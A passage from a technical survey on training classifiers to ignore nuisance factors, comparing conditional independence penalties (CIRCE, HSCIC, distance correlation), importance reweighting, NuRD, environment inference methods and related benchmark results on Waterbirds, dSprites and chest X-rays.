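for all square-integrable functions g and h. The bracket is the part of h that the label does not predict. It doesn't involve the network, so we can estimate it before training.

If the constraint holds, then among examples that share a label, the average product equals the product of the two averages, so the bracket averages zero. To prove the converse, we set h(Z, Y) = w(Y)·v(Z). The left-hand side becomes E[w(Y) · Cov(g, v | Y)], which is zero for every w only if the covariance is zero at almost every label.

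In the toy problem, let h be the background Z itself. Its average is 0.9 for waterbirds and 0.1 for landbirds, so the residual is 0.1 for a waterbird on water and −0.9 for one on land. For landbirds it is 0.9 on water and −0.1 on land. Multiplying each rule's answer (1 for "waterbird") by the residual and averaging gives:

| Rule | Contribution of waterbirds | Contribution of landbirds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
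| Follow B | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| Follow C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow C on water, contradict it on land | 0.027 | −0.027 | 0 |

The total alone does not detect the rule in the last row, because that rule's dependence on the background has opposite signs for waterbirds and landbirds, which cancel in the sum. Including a function w of the label prevents this cancellation. With w equal to 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds, the total for that rule is 0.027.

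CIRCE is the squared size of this covariance, taken over all the functions that the chosen kernels represent. The algorithm has one stage before training and one that runs on every batch:

1. Set aside m examples. Choose the bandwidth of the label kernel and the strength of regularisation by leave-one-out cross-validation, which has a closed form here.
2. Regress the kernel features ψ(Z) on Y, which gives an estimate μ(y) of their average at each label.
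3. On each batch of n examples, compute the residuals r_i = ψ(z_i) − μ(y_i).
4. Add λ times the following estimate to the loss:

CIRCE = 1/(n(n−1)) · Σ_{i,j} k(φ_i, φ_j) · k(y_i, y_j) · ⟨r_i, r_j⟩.

Two examples raise the penalty if they have similar labels and similar representations, and their nuisance values depart from their expected values in the same direction. Computing the penalty requires only the kernel values, not the features themselves.

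Pogodin and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate shrinks at the rate

1/√n + 1/m^{(β−1)/(2(β+p))}.

Here β, between 1 and 2, measures how smoothly the nuisance's distribution varies with the label, and p, between 0 and 1, depends on the label kernel. In the best case the second term is close to 1/m^{1/4}, so halving it takes 16 times as many held-out examples. This regression has an advantage over HSCIC because it can use far more data than one batch. In one experiment, the held-out set had 5,898 examples and each batch had 1,024.

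### Experiments with CIRCE and its rivals

Pogodin and colleagues compared CIRCE with HSCIC and with the generalised covariance measure (GCM) of Shah and Peters. GCM regresses both the prediction and the nuisance on the label, then takes a normalised covariance of the residuals. GCM averages over labels, like the total in the table above, so opposite effects can cancel.

On synthetic data with single-number variables, all three penalties made predictions almost insensitive to the nuisance, with nearly the same loss of accuracy. With labels of up to 20 dimensions, HSCIC got worse as dimensions were added and failed completely at 20, while GCM lost more accuracy than CIRCE. When the nuisance had many dimensions instead, HSCIC and CIRCE did about equally well.

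Another experiment used dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes. The network predicted a shape's vertical position, and its horizontal position was the nuisance. The two positions were associated in training and unrelated in testing. When the association was linear, CIRCE matched GCM and beat HSCIC. In a nonlinear version, the recorded nuisance was a random number, positive or negative with equal probability, and the horizontal position depended on its square. The number and its square are uncorrelated, so GCM barely penalised a network that used the horizontal position. CIRCE did best in this version, followed by HSCIC. On Extended Yale-B, a set of face photographs under varied lighting, the task was to predict camera pose regardless of the light's direction, and CIRCE's advantage over HSCIC was small.

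*DISCO* provides a later comparison. It includes an older measure, conditional distance correlation, in a new form efficient enough for training networks. This measure uses distances between examples instead of similarities, gives more weight to examples with similar labels, and divides by the spread of each variable, so its value lies between 0 and 1. The datasets include a different version of dSprites; Blob, which contains images of two bright blobs, only one of which matters; and FairFace, where the label is sex and the nuisance is skin tone. All models were trained on biased data and tested on data without the bias, except that the MNLI column gives worst-group accuracy. The first two columns show R², the share of variance explained, and the next three show balanced accuracy.

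| Method | dSprites | Blob | Yale-B | FairFace | Waterbirds | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.417 | 0.281 | 60.7% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 61.6% |
| Adversarial | 0.467 | 0.647 | 69.2% | 84.6% | 84.5% | 35.6% |
| Conditional MMD | n/a | n/a | n/a | 82.4% | 85.3% | 62.7% |
| HSCIC | 0.568 | 0.470 | 70.8% | 74.8% | 85.3% | 71.6% |
| CIRCE | 0.606 | 0.748 | 68.1% | 82.2% | 89.4% | 51.6% |
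| Distance correlation | 0.688 | 0.759 | 80.4% | 86.0% | 86.7% | 75.1% |

CIRCE beat HSCIC on four of the six datasets, but on MNLI it did worse than plain training. Distance correlation was the best of these methods on every dataset except Waterbirds, where CIRCE may have benefited from a wider search over settings. The developers of the estimator in the last row ran the comparison, but they gave most competing methods more settings to try than their own. The scores also depend heavily on implementation details. Correcting a coding error in a faster version of distance correlation raised its dSprites score from 0.619 to 0.687, more than the difference between HSCIC and CIRCE.

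### What a penalty of zero means

With suitable kernels and unlimited data, CIRCE is zero exactly when the conditional constraint holds. Finite data cannot give the same assurance if the label is continuous. Shah and Peters consider any test of conditional independence that has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm on every continuous distribution where the independence holds. They prove that, however large the sample, such a test has at most a 5% chance of detecting dependence on any continuous distribution where the independence fails, which is no better than reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

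The proof starts with data in which f and Z are dependent given Y. It then changes Y very slightly, by writing the leading digits of f far down in Y's expansion. The new label determines f almost exactly, and after a little noise is added to f, f and Z are independent given the new label. But the data have hardly changed, so the test gives almost the same result as before. A test that detected the original dependence would therefore raise a false alarm here.

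*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which two variables each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of the conditioning variable plus independent noise. The two are conditionally independent but look strongly dependent, and nobody would discover the explanation without knowing which digit to check.

The theorem does not cover labels that take only a few values, such as the kind of bird, because we can run an ordinary independence test within each value. For continuous labels, it means that a penalty's value is informative only under assumptions about how smoothly the other variables change with the label. Information is rarely hidden in the distant digits of real data, but He, Pogodin and colleagues show that ordinary errors also cause problems.

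A kernel penalty can be zero even when the prediction depends on the nuisance factor, if the kernel on the label is too wide. For example, the two may be positively correlated at some labels and negatively at others, so that a very wide kernel averages the correlations to zero. A very narrow kernel leaves too few pairs of examples with similar enough labels to compare. The best width depends on how quickly the correlation changes with the label, and may have little to do with the width that suits the regressions.

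Regression errors have the opposite effect and create dependence where there is none. If the regression in the toy problem predicted 0.5 for every background, the rule that follows C would have a covariance of 0.12 with the residuals instead of the correct 0. The conditional penalty would then discourage using C, as the marginal penalty does. In a synthetic test, He, Pogodin and colleagues found that some kernel widths produced many false alarms with 200 examples for the regressions, but that false alarms stayed under control at every width with 1,000. They also prove that a valid and powerful test exists if the conditional mean embeddings are known exactly, so the only difficulty is estimating them.

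They consider CIRCE useful for training but generally much worse as a test of conditional independence. A low CIRCE value at the end of training is therefore weak evidence of conditional independence. Measuring the error on data where the nuisance factor and the label are associated differently is a more direct check of robustness.

### Bandwidth

The usual default is the median heuristic, which sets σ² to the median squared distance between pairs of examples. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs for Kernel and Distance based High Dimensional Two Sample Testing* (2015) describes it as reasonable when the scale of the data is unknown.

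Bandwidth also changes the effective weight of the penalty. For predictions of 0 or 1, a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives an MMD² of 0.79 times the squared gap in mean prediction between backgrounds. With σ = 10 the factor is 0.01, so λ would have to be about 80 times larger for the same effect. If σ is very small and the predictions are continuous, almost no two examples have similar predictions under the kernel, and the estimate is mostly noise.

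If the bandwidth is fixed and the penalty applies to a representation, the network can reduce the penalty without changing its predictions. For example, it can divide all its features by 100 and multiply the weights of the next layer by 100. The kernel then gives nearly the same value for every pair of examples, so the penalty is nearly zero. Recomputing the bandwidth from the median distance in each batch prevents this, as does using a measure that divides by the spread, such as distance correlation.

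### Outputs, representations and overfitting

Constraining the representation also constrains the output, but dependence in a high-dimensional representation is harder to estimate from a batch, and the constraint can be stricter than necessary. In the first section's example with inputs y − z and y + z, a network may have to carry z through its early layers before it cancels z by adding the inputs. *DISCO* applies the penalty to the final prediction so that earlier layers can still use the nuisance.

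A penalty on the output is more vulnerable to overfitting. Suppose a large network memorises its training images and gives the correct label for each with full confidence. Then f(X) = Y on the training data, so the prediction is the same for every image with a given label and the conditional penalty is zero. The network may still rely on the background when it classifies new images. This is a realistic risk on Waterbirds, where the network has only 56 waterbirds on land to memorise. Computing the penalty on held-out images would reveal the problem, provided they include enough of the rare combinations of bird and background.

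CIRCE's regression seems less prone to overfitting. Pogodin and colleagues normally kept the m examples used to fit it out of the network's training data, but on the nonlinear version of dSprites, also training the network on those examples made little difference.

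## Reweighting the training data before penalising

In the toy problem, the rule that follows C incurs a penalty under the marginal constraint only because water scenes contain more waterbirds. We can remove that association by weighting the training images before we compute any loss or penalty.

### Weights for the balanced distribution

The balanced distribution P° keeps the training data's mix of labels, its mix of nuisance values and the way each combination produces an image, but makes label and nuisance independent:

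P°(X, Y, Z) = P(Y) · P(Z) · P(X | Y, Z).

To turn an average over the training data into an average over P°, we multiply each example by the importance weight

u(y, z) = P(y) · P(z) / P(y, z).

In the toy problem, each combination of bird and background would make up 25% of the images under independence. The matching combinations actually make up 45% each, so their weight is 0.25/0.45 = 0.56. The mismatched ones make up 5% each and get a weight of 5. The weighted shares are:

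| Bird and background | Weight | C = 1 | C = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Waterbird on land | 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Landbird on water | 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Landbird on land | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

C now equals 1 in half of the water images and half of the land images, so it satisfies the marginal constraint as well as the conditional one. The rule that follows the background has a weighted error of 0.50, while the rule that follows C still has 0.20. C therefore has the lowest total for every λ, including zero. With unlimited data, the weights alone would be enough here.

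With limited data, the weights add noise because a few images carry much of the total weight. In the toy problem, a tenth of the images carry half of it, and the effective sample size is 36% of the actual number of images. The effective sample size, (Σu)²/Σu², is roughly the number of equally weighted images that would give an equally precise average. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 training images of a waterbird on land would get a weight of about 15, so a few unusual images could sway the result.

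### A weighted loss with a weighted penalty

Makar and colleagues use a penalty to reduce this noise. They minimise

Σ_i u_i · ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + λ · MMD²_u,

where MMD_u compares the representations of water images with those of land images, and each pair of images counts in proportion to the product of their weights. This is a marginal penalty, computed as if the data came from P°. It also estimates the quantity τ in the earlier bound, which limits the extra risk under a correlation shift to 2τ.

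The weighted method doesn't split the batch by label, so it avoids the very small groups that make the conditional penalty noisy. On Waterbirds with batches of 16, it was far more accurate than a conditional MMD penalty.

Because a network can overfit the penalty, Makar and colleagues choose λ and the kernel bandwidth in two steps:

1. Compute the weighted MMD on five folds of validation data, and discard any model for which a t-test finds the average significantly different from zero.
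2. Among the remaining models, pick the one with the best weighted performance.

A test on five numbers has little power, so a model can pass it while some dependence remains.

### How a true constraint reduces variance

Regularisation usually reduces variance but increases bias, because ruling out some functions makes the result less sensitive to the particular sample but may also rule out the best function. Under P°, the best risk-invariant predictor satisfies the marginal constraint, so the constraint reduces variance without ruling out that predictor. Makar and colleagues call this reduction a "free lunch".

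They work out the size of the effect for a linear score w·x. Let Δ be the difference between the average land image and the average water image under P°. A limit of τ on the MMD keeps the part of w that points along Δ no larger than τ/‖Δ‖, so with τ = 0 the classifier ignores that direction. They then bound the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels and hence how easily it overfits:

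- With only a limit A on the size of w, the bound is A·√(b² + s²)/√n.
- With τ = 0 as well, it is A·s/√n.

Here b is the largest extent of the inputs along Δ, s is their largest extent in the other directions, and n is the number of examples. If the background dominates the image and b is three times s, the constraint lowers the bound by a factor of √10, the same reduction as using ten times as many images. These are upper bounds, so the actual gain may be smaller.

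Correlated data reduce the benefit. The main term in the paper's bound for weighted training has n divided by the average squared weight in place of n. That average is 2.78 in the toy problem, so the effective sample size is again 36% of n.

### Results on birds and chest X-rays

Makar and colleagues built their own version of Waterbirds from gulls and warblers, and repeated the experiment 20 times. When they trained on balanced data, every method continued to perform well under shift, but the MMD penalty gave the best results on every test distribution. The penalty's advantage supports the variance argument, since the training data contained no spurious association to remove. However, they had selected backgrounds that clearly showed water or land. With the full set of backgrounds, some of which show very little water, the methods did about equally well.

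When the background matched the bird in 90% of the training images, combining the weighted loss with the weighted penalty worked best, especially on test data far from the training distribution. A marginal penalty without weights gave a classifier that was fairly robust but performed poorly everywhere. In an ablation, weighting the penalty made the largest difference, followed by the two-step validation.

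The second task was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the nuisance. In the training data, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. In the shifted test data, half of each sex had it. The figures are AUROC averaged over five runs. Plain training includes an L2 penalty on the network's weights.

| Method | Shifted test data | Test data like the training data |
|---|---|---|
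| Weighted loss and weighted MMD | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Conditional MMD, no weights | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Marginal MMD, no weights | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Weighted loss only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Plain training | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The combined method beat weighting alone by 0.06 under shift, a difference well outside the standard errors, though weighting alone does better in some larger benchmark comparisons. The gap to plain training is harder to interpret because plain training is a weak baseline. It reached an AUROC of only 0.71 on data like the training set, where, given the proportions above, a rule using only the patient's sex would reach 0.86.

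The combined method is also not fully invariant. A classifier that satisfied the conditional constraint would have the same AUROC on both test sets, because its scores would have the same distribution within each label. The combined method's AUROC fell by 0.10, while the conditional penalty's fell by only 0.02. The conditional penalty therefore probably came closer to satisfying the constraint but kept less of the useful information.

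### When features mix label and nuisance

Makar and colleagues assume that the input determines the causal feature exactly. Without that assumption, balancing can leave a classifier dependent on the nuisance even with unlimited data, as in the earlier example from Puli and colleagues. In that example, y is a standard normal variable and z is a·y plus noise, where a varies between environments. The features are x₁ = y − z and x₂ = y + z, each plus noise, with more noise in x₁.

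In the balanced distribution, a is 0 and the best prediction of y is 0.26·x₁ + 0.43·x₂. It gives x₂ more weight because x₂ is less noisy, so the two copies of z do not fully cancel and 0.17·z remains. This remainder adds only a little noise under P°, but it shifts every prediction in an environment where z is correlated with the label.

The next table shows how much each predictor improves on ignoring the input, in average log-likelihood (nats):

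| Predictor | a = 1 | a = 0 | a = −1 | a = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for a = 1 (plain training) | 0.86 | 0.29 | −0.81 | −4.59 |
| Best for a = 0 (balanced training) | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| Best using only x₁ + x₂ | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Balancing makes the predictor much more robust, but under a strong enough shift the predictor still does worse than one that ignores the input. Predicting from the sum x₁ + x₂ is slightly less accurate under P°, but it never does worse than ignoring the input.

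### Nuisance-randomised distillation

Puli and colleagues call a representation uncorrelating if Y ⊥ Z | φ(X) under P°, meaning that once φ(X) is known, the nuisance adds no information about the label. The sum x₁ + x₂ is uncorrelating, but the pair (x₁, x₂) is not, because someone who also knew z could subtract it and predict y better.

They prove that predictions from an uncorrelating representation, fitted under P°, are at least as good as ignoring the input in every environment of the family. If one uncorrelating representation makes all the others redundant, they also prove that it is the best of them in every environment. The uncorrelating representation with the most information about the label under P° performs equally well. Their method, nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD), first creates balanced data and then searches for this representation.

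Penalising I(Y; Z | φ) directly can lead to a representation that doesn't help predict the label. For example, the difference x₂ − x₁ is uncorrelating because it contains only the nuisance and noise. Training can get stuck there because adding a little information about the label raises the penalty by more than it lowers the loss. Puli and colleagues therefore also require φ ⊥ Z. Both requirements hold exactly when the pair (φ, Y) is independent of Z, so the penalty becomes I((φ, Y); Z).

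The chain rule for mutual information splits this penalty in two ways:

I((φ, Y); Z) = I(φ; Z) + I(Y; Z | φ)

I((φ, Y); Z) = I(Y; Z) + I(φ; Z | Y).

The first line contains the two requirements. The second is the identity from the section on mutual-information penalties. Since I(Y; Z) is zero under P°, the penalty equals the conditional penalty, I(φ; Z | Y). For the toy problem under P°, in bits:

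| Representation | I(φ; Z) | I(Y; Z given φ) | I(φ; Z given Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C on water, its opposite on land | 0 | 0.278 | 0.278 |

A marginal penalty does not detect the dependence in the last row, so only the prediction loss penalises that representation. Weighting also raises the conditional penalty on B from 0.469 bits to 1 bit, because examples with mismatched backgrounds get more weight.

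Puli and colleagues estimate the penalty with a small classifier that distinguishes real triples (φ(x), y, z) from shuffled ones, much as Mukherjee and colleagues do. The estimate is the weighted average of the classifier's log-odds on real triples.

In NuRD, the nuisance can be a whole image region, such as the border of a photograph, so counting combinations of label and nuisance is not a workable way to get the weights. NuRD instead trains a network to predict the label from the border and weights each image by P(y)/P(y | z), which equals u(y, z). A network that memorised its training images would give every correct label a probability of 1. With equally common labels, all the weights would then be equal and the reweighting would have no effect. To prevent this, NuRD splits the data into folds and computes the weights for each fold with a network trained on the others. A second version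 of NuRD skips the weights and trains a generative model to draw new images for independently chosen labels and nuisances.

In each experiment below, the nuisance agreed with the label in 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images.

| Dataset | Nuisance given to NuRD | Plain training | NuRD, weights | NuRD, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 0 and 1 | Most intense pixel | 10% | 75% | 68% |
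| Waterbirds | Image border | 66% | 83% | About 50% |
| Chest X-rays from two collections | Image border | 37% | 61% | 41% |

On the digits, 75% is the best possible accuracy without colour. On Waterbirds, a model trained on truly balanced photographs reached 90%, so the border alone gave the method most of the information it needed, without anyone having to cut out the birds. The X-ray result is much weaker, probably because scanners alter the whole image in ways the border only partly reveals. The table compares NuRD only with plain training, so we can't tell from it how much the penalty improved on reweighting alone.

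The joint constraint can also be too strict. Suppose that water always hides the birds' feet, while on land the feet identify the bird in 90% of images. A sensible classifier would use the feet on land and give an uncertain prediction on water, but the constraint forbids this. The representation cannot distinguish the two kinds of bird on water, and its distribution within each label must be the same on both backgrounds, so it cannot distinguish them on land either. Puli and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that an uncorrelating representation can outperform every jointly independent one.

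### Data from interventions

Researchers can sometimes break the association by experiment instead of by weighting, for example by pasting birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, combine a small amount of such interventional data with ordinary data. Their method, RepLIn, trains one representation to predict the label and another to predict the nuisance. It penalises a normalised HSIC between the two, but only on interventional examples, because label and nuisance are associated in the ordinary data and accurate representations of them should be dependent there too. An extra term strengthens each representation's dependence on its own target, so that the network cannot lower the penalty by learning irrelevant features.

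For linear models, two useful solutions reduce the penalty to zero. Either each representation encodes its own variable, which is the correct solution, or the two are swapped, so that the label's representation encodes the nuisance and vice versa. Only prediction error distinguishes these solutions, and the swapped one may predict well on ordinary data. Sreekumar and Boddeti derive a proportion of interventional data that is enough to give the correct solution the lower training error.

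They tested RepLIn on synthetic points arranged like a windmill, where the label determines the blade and the nuisance determines the distance from the centre. In the ordinary data, the label and nuisance always had the same value. The table gives accuracy on interventional test data. Resampling means giving the ordinary and interventional data equal weight in training.

| Interventional share of training data | Plain training | Resampling | Best of six other methods | RepLIn with resampling |
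|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76.9% | 73.7% | 80.1% | 88.5% |
| 10% | 62.8% | 73.6% | 80.4% | 87.9% |
| 5% | 59.5% | 71.0% | 79.9% | 86.4% |
| 1% | 60.2% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 78.4% |

The penalty helped at every share, but resampling only weakly balances the data. Half the total weight stays on data where label and nuisance always agree, so the two still agree in 75% of the weighted data. Weights that matched P° exactly might have closed some of the gap.

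The gains were less consistent in other experiments. On smile recognition in portraits, with gender as the associated factor, RepLIn reduced the relative loss of accuracy under intervention by 4 to 7 percentage points compared with resampling alone. On synthetic data with five variables, it raised accuracy by 7 to 16 points when half of the data were interventional, but gave no consistent gain when the share was 10% or less.

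### Missing combinations

All of these methods need every combination of label and nuisance value to occur in the training data. If no waterbird appears on land, the formula for that combination's weight divides by zero, and reweighting the other images cannot supply the missing examples. A combination that is present but rare still reduces the effective sample size. If the background in the toy problem matches the bird in a share p of images, the effective sample is a fraction 4p(1 − p) of the data, which is 36% at p = 0.90, 19% at 0.95 and 4% at 0.99.

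Reweighting requires every label to be possible for every value of the nuisance that occurs, which is hard to check when the nuisance is an image region. Even when all the combinations exist, a network that is overconfident about P(y | z) produces a few very large weights. Generating images avoids dividing by P(y | z), but a generative model trained without waterbirds on land has to extrapolate to produce one. Interventions can provide real examples of missing combinations. In the windmill experiment, every training example in which label and nuisance differed came from an intervention.

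## Nuisance factors that are unlabelled, numerous or continuous

Most of the penalties described so far need the value of the nuisance for every training example. Many datasets don't record it, and others record dozens of variables of which only a few matter. Methods that substitute for the missing labels rely on assumptions about the data or about what plain training learns. When these assumptions fail, the methods can remove the causal feature instead of the nuisance.

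### Two accounts of the same data

As the first section explained, the toy training data alone don't show whether B or C is the nuisance. Pooling images from several places doesn't help if nobody recorded the places. Suppose half the images come from each of two sites. Two accounts then produce exactly the same pooled data:

- C agrees with the label in 80% of images at both sites, while B agrees in 95% at one site and 85% at the other.
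- B agrees with the label in 90% of images at both sites, while C agrees in 90% at one site and 70% at the other.

B is the unstable feature in one account, and C is in the other. A method that uses only inputs and labels gives the same classifier in both cases, so it cannot be right in both. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) uses an example of this kind and proves more generally that, whenever the nuisance is associated with the label, the same pooled data could have come from a different set of causal features that includes part of the nuisance.

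*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for graph data, where two methods that infer environments did worse than plain training. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) describes the problem as circular, because finding spurious correlations requires suitable environments, and defining those environments requires knowing which correlations are spurious. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) points out that the symmetry also makes it hard to choose which new examples to label.

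### Splitting the representation

One substitute for nuisance labels is to make the network sort its own features. Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Unified Adversarial Invariance*, extend a method they published in 2018. It divides the representation into e₁, which should hold what predicts the label, and e₂, which should hold everything else:

1. An encoder computes e₁ and e₂ from the input.
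2. A predictor estimates the label from e₁ alone.
3. A decoder reconstructs the input from e₂ and a copy of e₁ in which random entries are set to zero. Since the copy is unreliable, storing information in e₂ improves the reconstruction.
4. Two adversaries try to predict e₂ from e₁ and e₁ from e₂. The encoder learns to defeat them, which discourages it from storing the same information twice.

The weights α and β set the importance of prediction and reconstruction. Jaiswal and colleagues tested the method on Extended Yale-B, where the label was the person's identity and the nuisance was one of five lighting directions. The method identified 95% of the test faces, compared with 82% to 89% for four methods that used lighting labels. A new attacker predicted the lighting from e₁ with 24% accuracy, compared with 60% for a plain network. Without the two adversaries, identification accuracy was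 94% and the attacker's accuracy was 28%, so most of the improvement came from the competition between prediction and reconstruction.

The method assumes that the nuisance is independent of the label. This held in the training set, which had 190 images of 38 people under five lighting directions. It fails in the toy problem, where B and C both predict the label and so both belong in e₁. Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add an adversary trained on nuisance labels for such cases. They also warn that too large a β removes useful information from e₁. In the toy problem, C would be removed first, because the two features are equally useful for reconstruction but B predicts the label better.

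### Inferring groups from a plain model's errors

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use the mistakes of a plainly trained model. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model f in the ordinary way and freeze it.
2. Give each example i a probability q_i(e) of belonging to environment e. Choose these probabilities to maximise the IRM penalty, using (1/N) · Σ_i q_i(e) · ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) as the loss in environment e.
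3. Train a new model on the inferred environments, using IRM or Group DRO.

The method needs a reference model that relies on the nuisance. In the toy problem, plain training produces a model that relies on B. The split that most violates IRM's requirement then puts images whose background matches the bird in one environment and the rest in the other. B is always right in the first environment and always wrong in the second, while C is right 80% of the time in both, so IRM keeps C.

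If the background matches in only 70% of the training images, plain training relies on the bird, and the same procedure separates the images by whether the bird predicts the label correctly. The bird's accuracy then differs between environments, while the background's is 70% in both, so IRM discards the bird and keeps the background.

Creager and colleagues observed both outcomes on coloured digits. With the usual 25% of labels wrong, colour predicted the training labels better than shape. EIIL then reached 68.4% accuracy on test data with the colour association reversed, compared with 13.8% for plain training and 65.5% for IRM with the original environments. When fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, shape was the better predictor, plain training did well and EIIL failed. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while Group DRO with true group labels reached 84.6%.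 Reference models for Waterbirds worked better when their training stopped early, probably because networks learn the background first.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a recent successor, still depends on some group labels. It divides the training examples into two halves according to how strongly the network's features support the correct label, trains with invariance penalties, and then refits the last layer on validation data with group labels. It reached 93.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. In a controlled comparison, removing the invariance penalties lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 73.0% before refitting, but changed it only from 90.3% to 90.7% after refitting. The labelled validation data therefore seem to account for most of the robustness.

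### A biased model as a stand-in

Other methods use a deliberately biased model, instead of environments, to weight the training examples. Learning from failure (LfF), as Creager and colleagues describe it, trains two models side by side and gives an example more weight in the second model's training if the biased model's loss on it is relatively high. This assumes that the biased model learns the nuisance and not the causal feature, for instance because the nuisance is easier to learn.

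A simplified version in the toy problem gives the biased model's errors the same total weight as its correct answers. If the biased model follows B, B is right in half of the weighted data and C in 80%, so the second model follows C. If the background matches in only 70% of images and the biased model follows C, C is right in half of the weighted data and B in 70%, so the second model follows the background. Using the biased model's output as Z in an independence penalty has the same weakness, because it penalizes whichever feature that model learned.

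Lin and colleagues tested these assumptions on two versions of the coloured digits. Shape is stable and colour is the nuisance in one version, and the roles are reversed in the other. The pooled training data have the same structure in both versions: colour agrees with the label in 85% of images and shape agrees in 75%.

| Method | Test accuracy, colour is the nuisance | Test accuracy, shape is the nuisance |
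|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL discarded colour in both versions, while LfF relied on colour in both. Only IRM, which received the environment labels, did well on both.

### Indirect information about environments

Lin and colleagues propose using other recorded variables, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns to assign examples to environments from these variables alone. It chooses the assignment that maximises an invariance penalty, while the classifier learns to minimise that penalty. The variables must satisfy two conditions:

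- Once the causal features are known, the variables add no information about the label.
- For every nuisance feature, the variables allow some division of the data in which that feature's relation to the label changes.

ZIN can discard causal features if the variables violate the first condition, and it can keep nuisances if they violate the second. EIIL assigns each example to an environment separately. This amounts to using the example's index as the extra variable, which violates the first condition.

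On CelebA, the task was to recognise smiles, with gender as an unrecorded nuisance. Plain training reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst test environment. ZIN did no better with one additional attribute, but reached 67.3% with seven, including youth and eyeglasses. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. When classifying land cover in Africa after training on other continents, ZIN reached 66.1% using location and 62.5% using climate, compared with 58.3% for plain training. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy with climate to climate variables being informative about land cover itself.

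### Noisy nuisance labels

Recorded nuisance values may also be wrong, and the effect depends on the kind of error. Suppose 10% of the toy backgrounds, chosen at random, are recorded wrongly. Half the waterbirds recorded on land are then really on water, and the measured gap within labels falls from 1 to 0.49 for the rule that follows B, while the gap for C stays at zero. The conditional penalty therefore still favours C, but only once λ exceeds about 0.2, whereas 0.1 was enough with correctly recorded backgrounds. Reducing the measured gap to exactly zero would remove all dependence on the background, but a measured gap of 0.05 would correspond to a true gap of about 0.10.

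Labels that are too coarse can hide dependence completely. If the label "water" covers both sea and lake, a classifier can favour "waterbird" at sea and "landbird" on lakes with no average gap between water and land.

Errors that depend on the bird are more harmful because they make the penalty discourage the causal feature. Suppose software labels the backgrounds, but in 10% of images reports "water" or "land" according to the bird's feet. C then has a gap of 0.16 within labels, and once λ exceeds about 1.8, always answering "waterbird" has a lower total than following C.

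### Many nuisances at once

Two labels and 12 binary nuisances give 8,192 combinations, more than the number of training images in Waterbirds. Penalising each nuisance separately needs only four groups per nuisance, but it can fail to penalise a classifier that outputs the exclusive-or of two nuisances.

Some recorded variables don't need a penalty. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, consider the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. The quality of the camera affects the image, so a classifier can exploit any association between camera and disease. A patient's sugar intake may cause the disease, but it probably doesn't change the photograph in any other way. Zheng and Makar select the relevant variables as follows:

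1. Drop any variable that is independent of the label given the other recorded variables.
2. On half of the training data, train a network to predict the remaining variables from the image.
3. On the other half, keep a variable only if the network's outputs depend on it given the label and the other variables.

Conditional independence tests have little power when one variable has thousands of dimensions, so the tests use the network's outputs instead of the image. The classifier then trains on weighted data with a weighted HSIC penalty for the selected variables. This requires every combination of the label and the selected nuisance variables to be possible, but not every combination that also includes the dropped variables.

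In a test on bird images, two variables were relevant, the background and artificial black patches, while ten others affected the label but not the image. The procedure selected exactly those two in all 10 simulations, while tests on the raw images did so in only one. Penalising all 12 variables gave less robust classifiers than penalising the selected two, but was still better than using no HSIC penalty.

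The evidence from retinal photographs is weaker. AUROC was 0.72 with the penalty, 0.69 with plain training and 0.68 with weighting alone when the association between artefacts and disease was reversed. The standard error of the first figure was 0.026. The experiment had only one nuisance factor, so it didn't test selection.

### Continuous nuisances

If we group a continuous nuisance into ranges, the classifier's scores can still depend on the nuisance within each range. For example, if we divide patients' ages at 50, a classifier that gives high scores to the very young and the very old may have the same average score in both groups. HSIC doesn't require grouping, and neither does CIRCE when the label is also continuous.

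Balancing the data also becomes harder, because we cannot count how often each combination of label and nuisance occurs. Zheng and Makar use permutation weighting. They shuffle the labels across the training examples, train a classifier to distinguish shuffled label-nuisance pairs from real ones, and weight each example by r/(1 − r), where r is the estimated probability that its pair is shuffled. In the toy problem, a waterbird on water makes up 45% of real pairs and 25% of shuffled pairs, so r is 0.36 and the weight is 0.56, as before. The method allows continuous variables, but their experiments used only binary nuisances.

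### Learning the constraint without a graph

Even with environment labels, someone has to choose which independence to impose. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* tries to learn this choice from data. Its method, SaCRL, uses HSIC to measure how far a representation violates each of φ ⊥ E | Y, Y ⊥ E | φ and φ ⊥ E. Calling these violations V₁, V₂ and V₃, it minimises

loss in the worst environments − (λ/β) · log Σ_k exp(−β · V_k).

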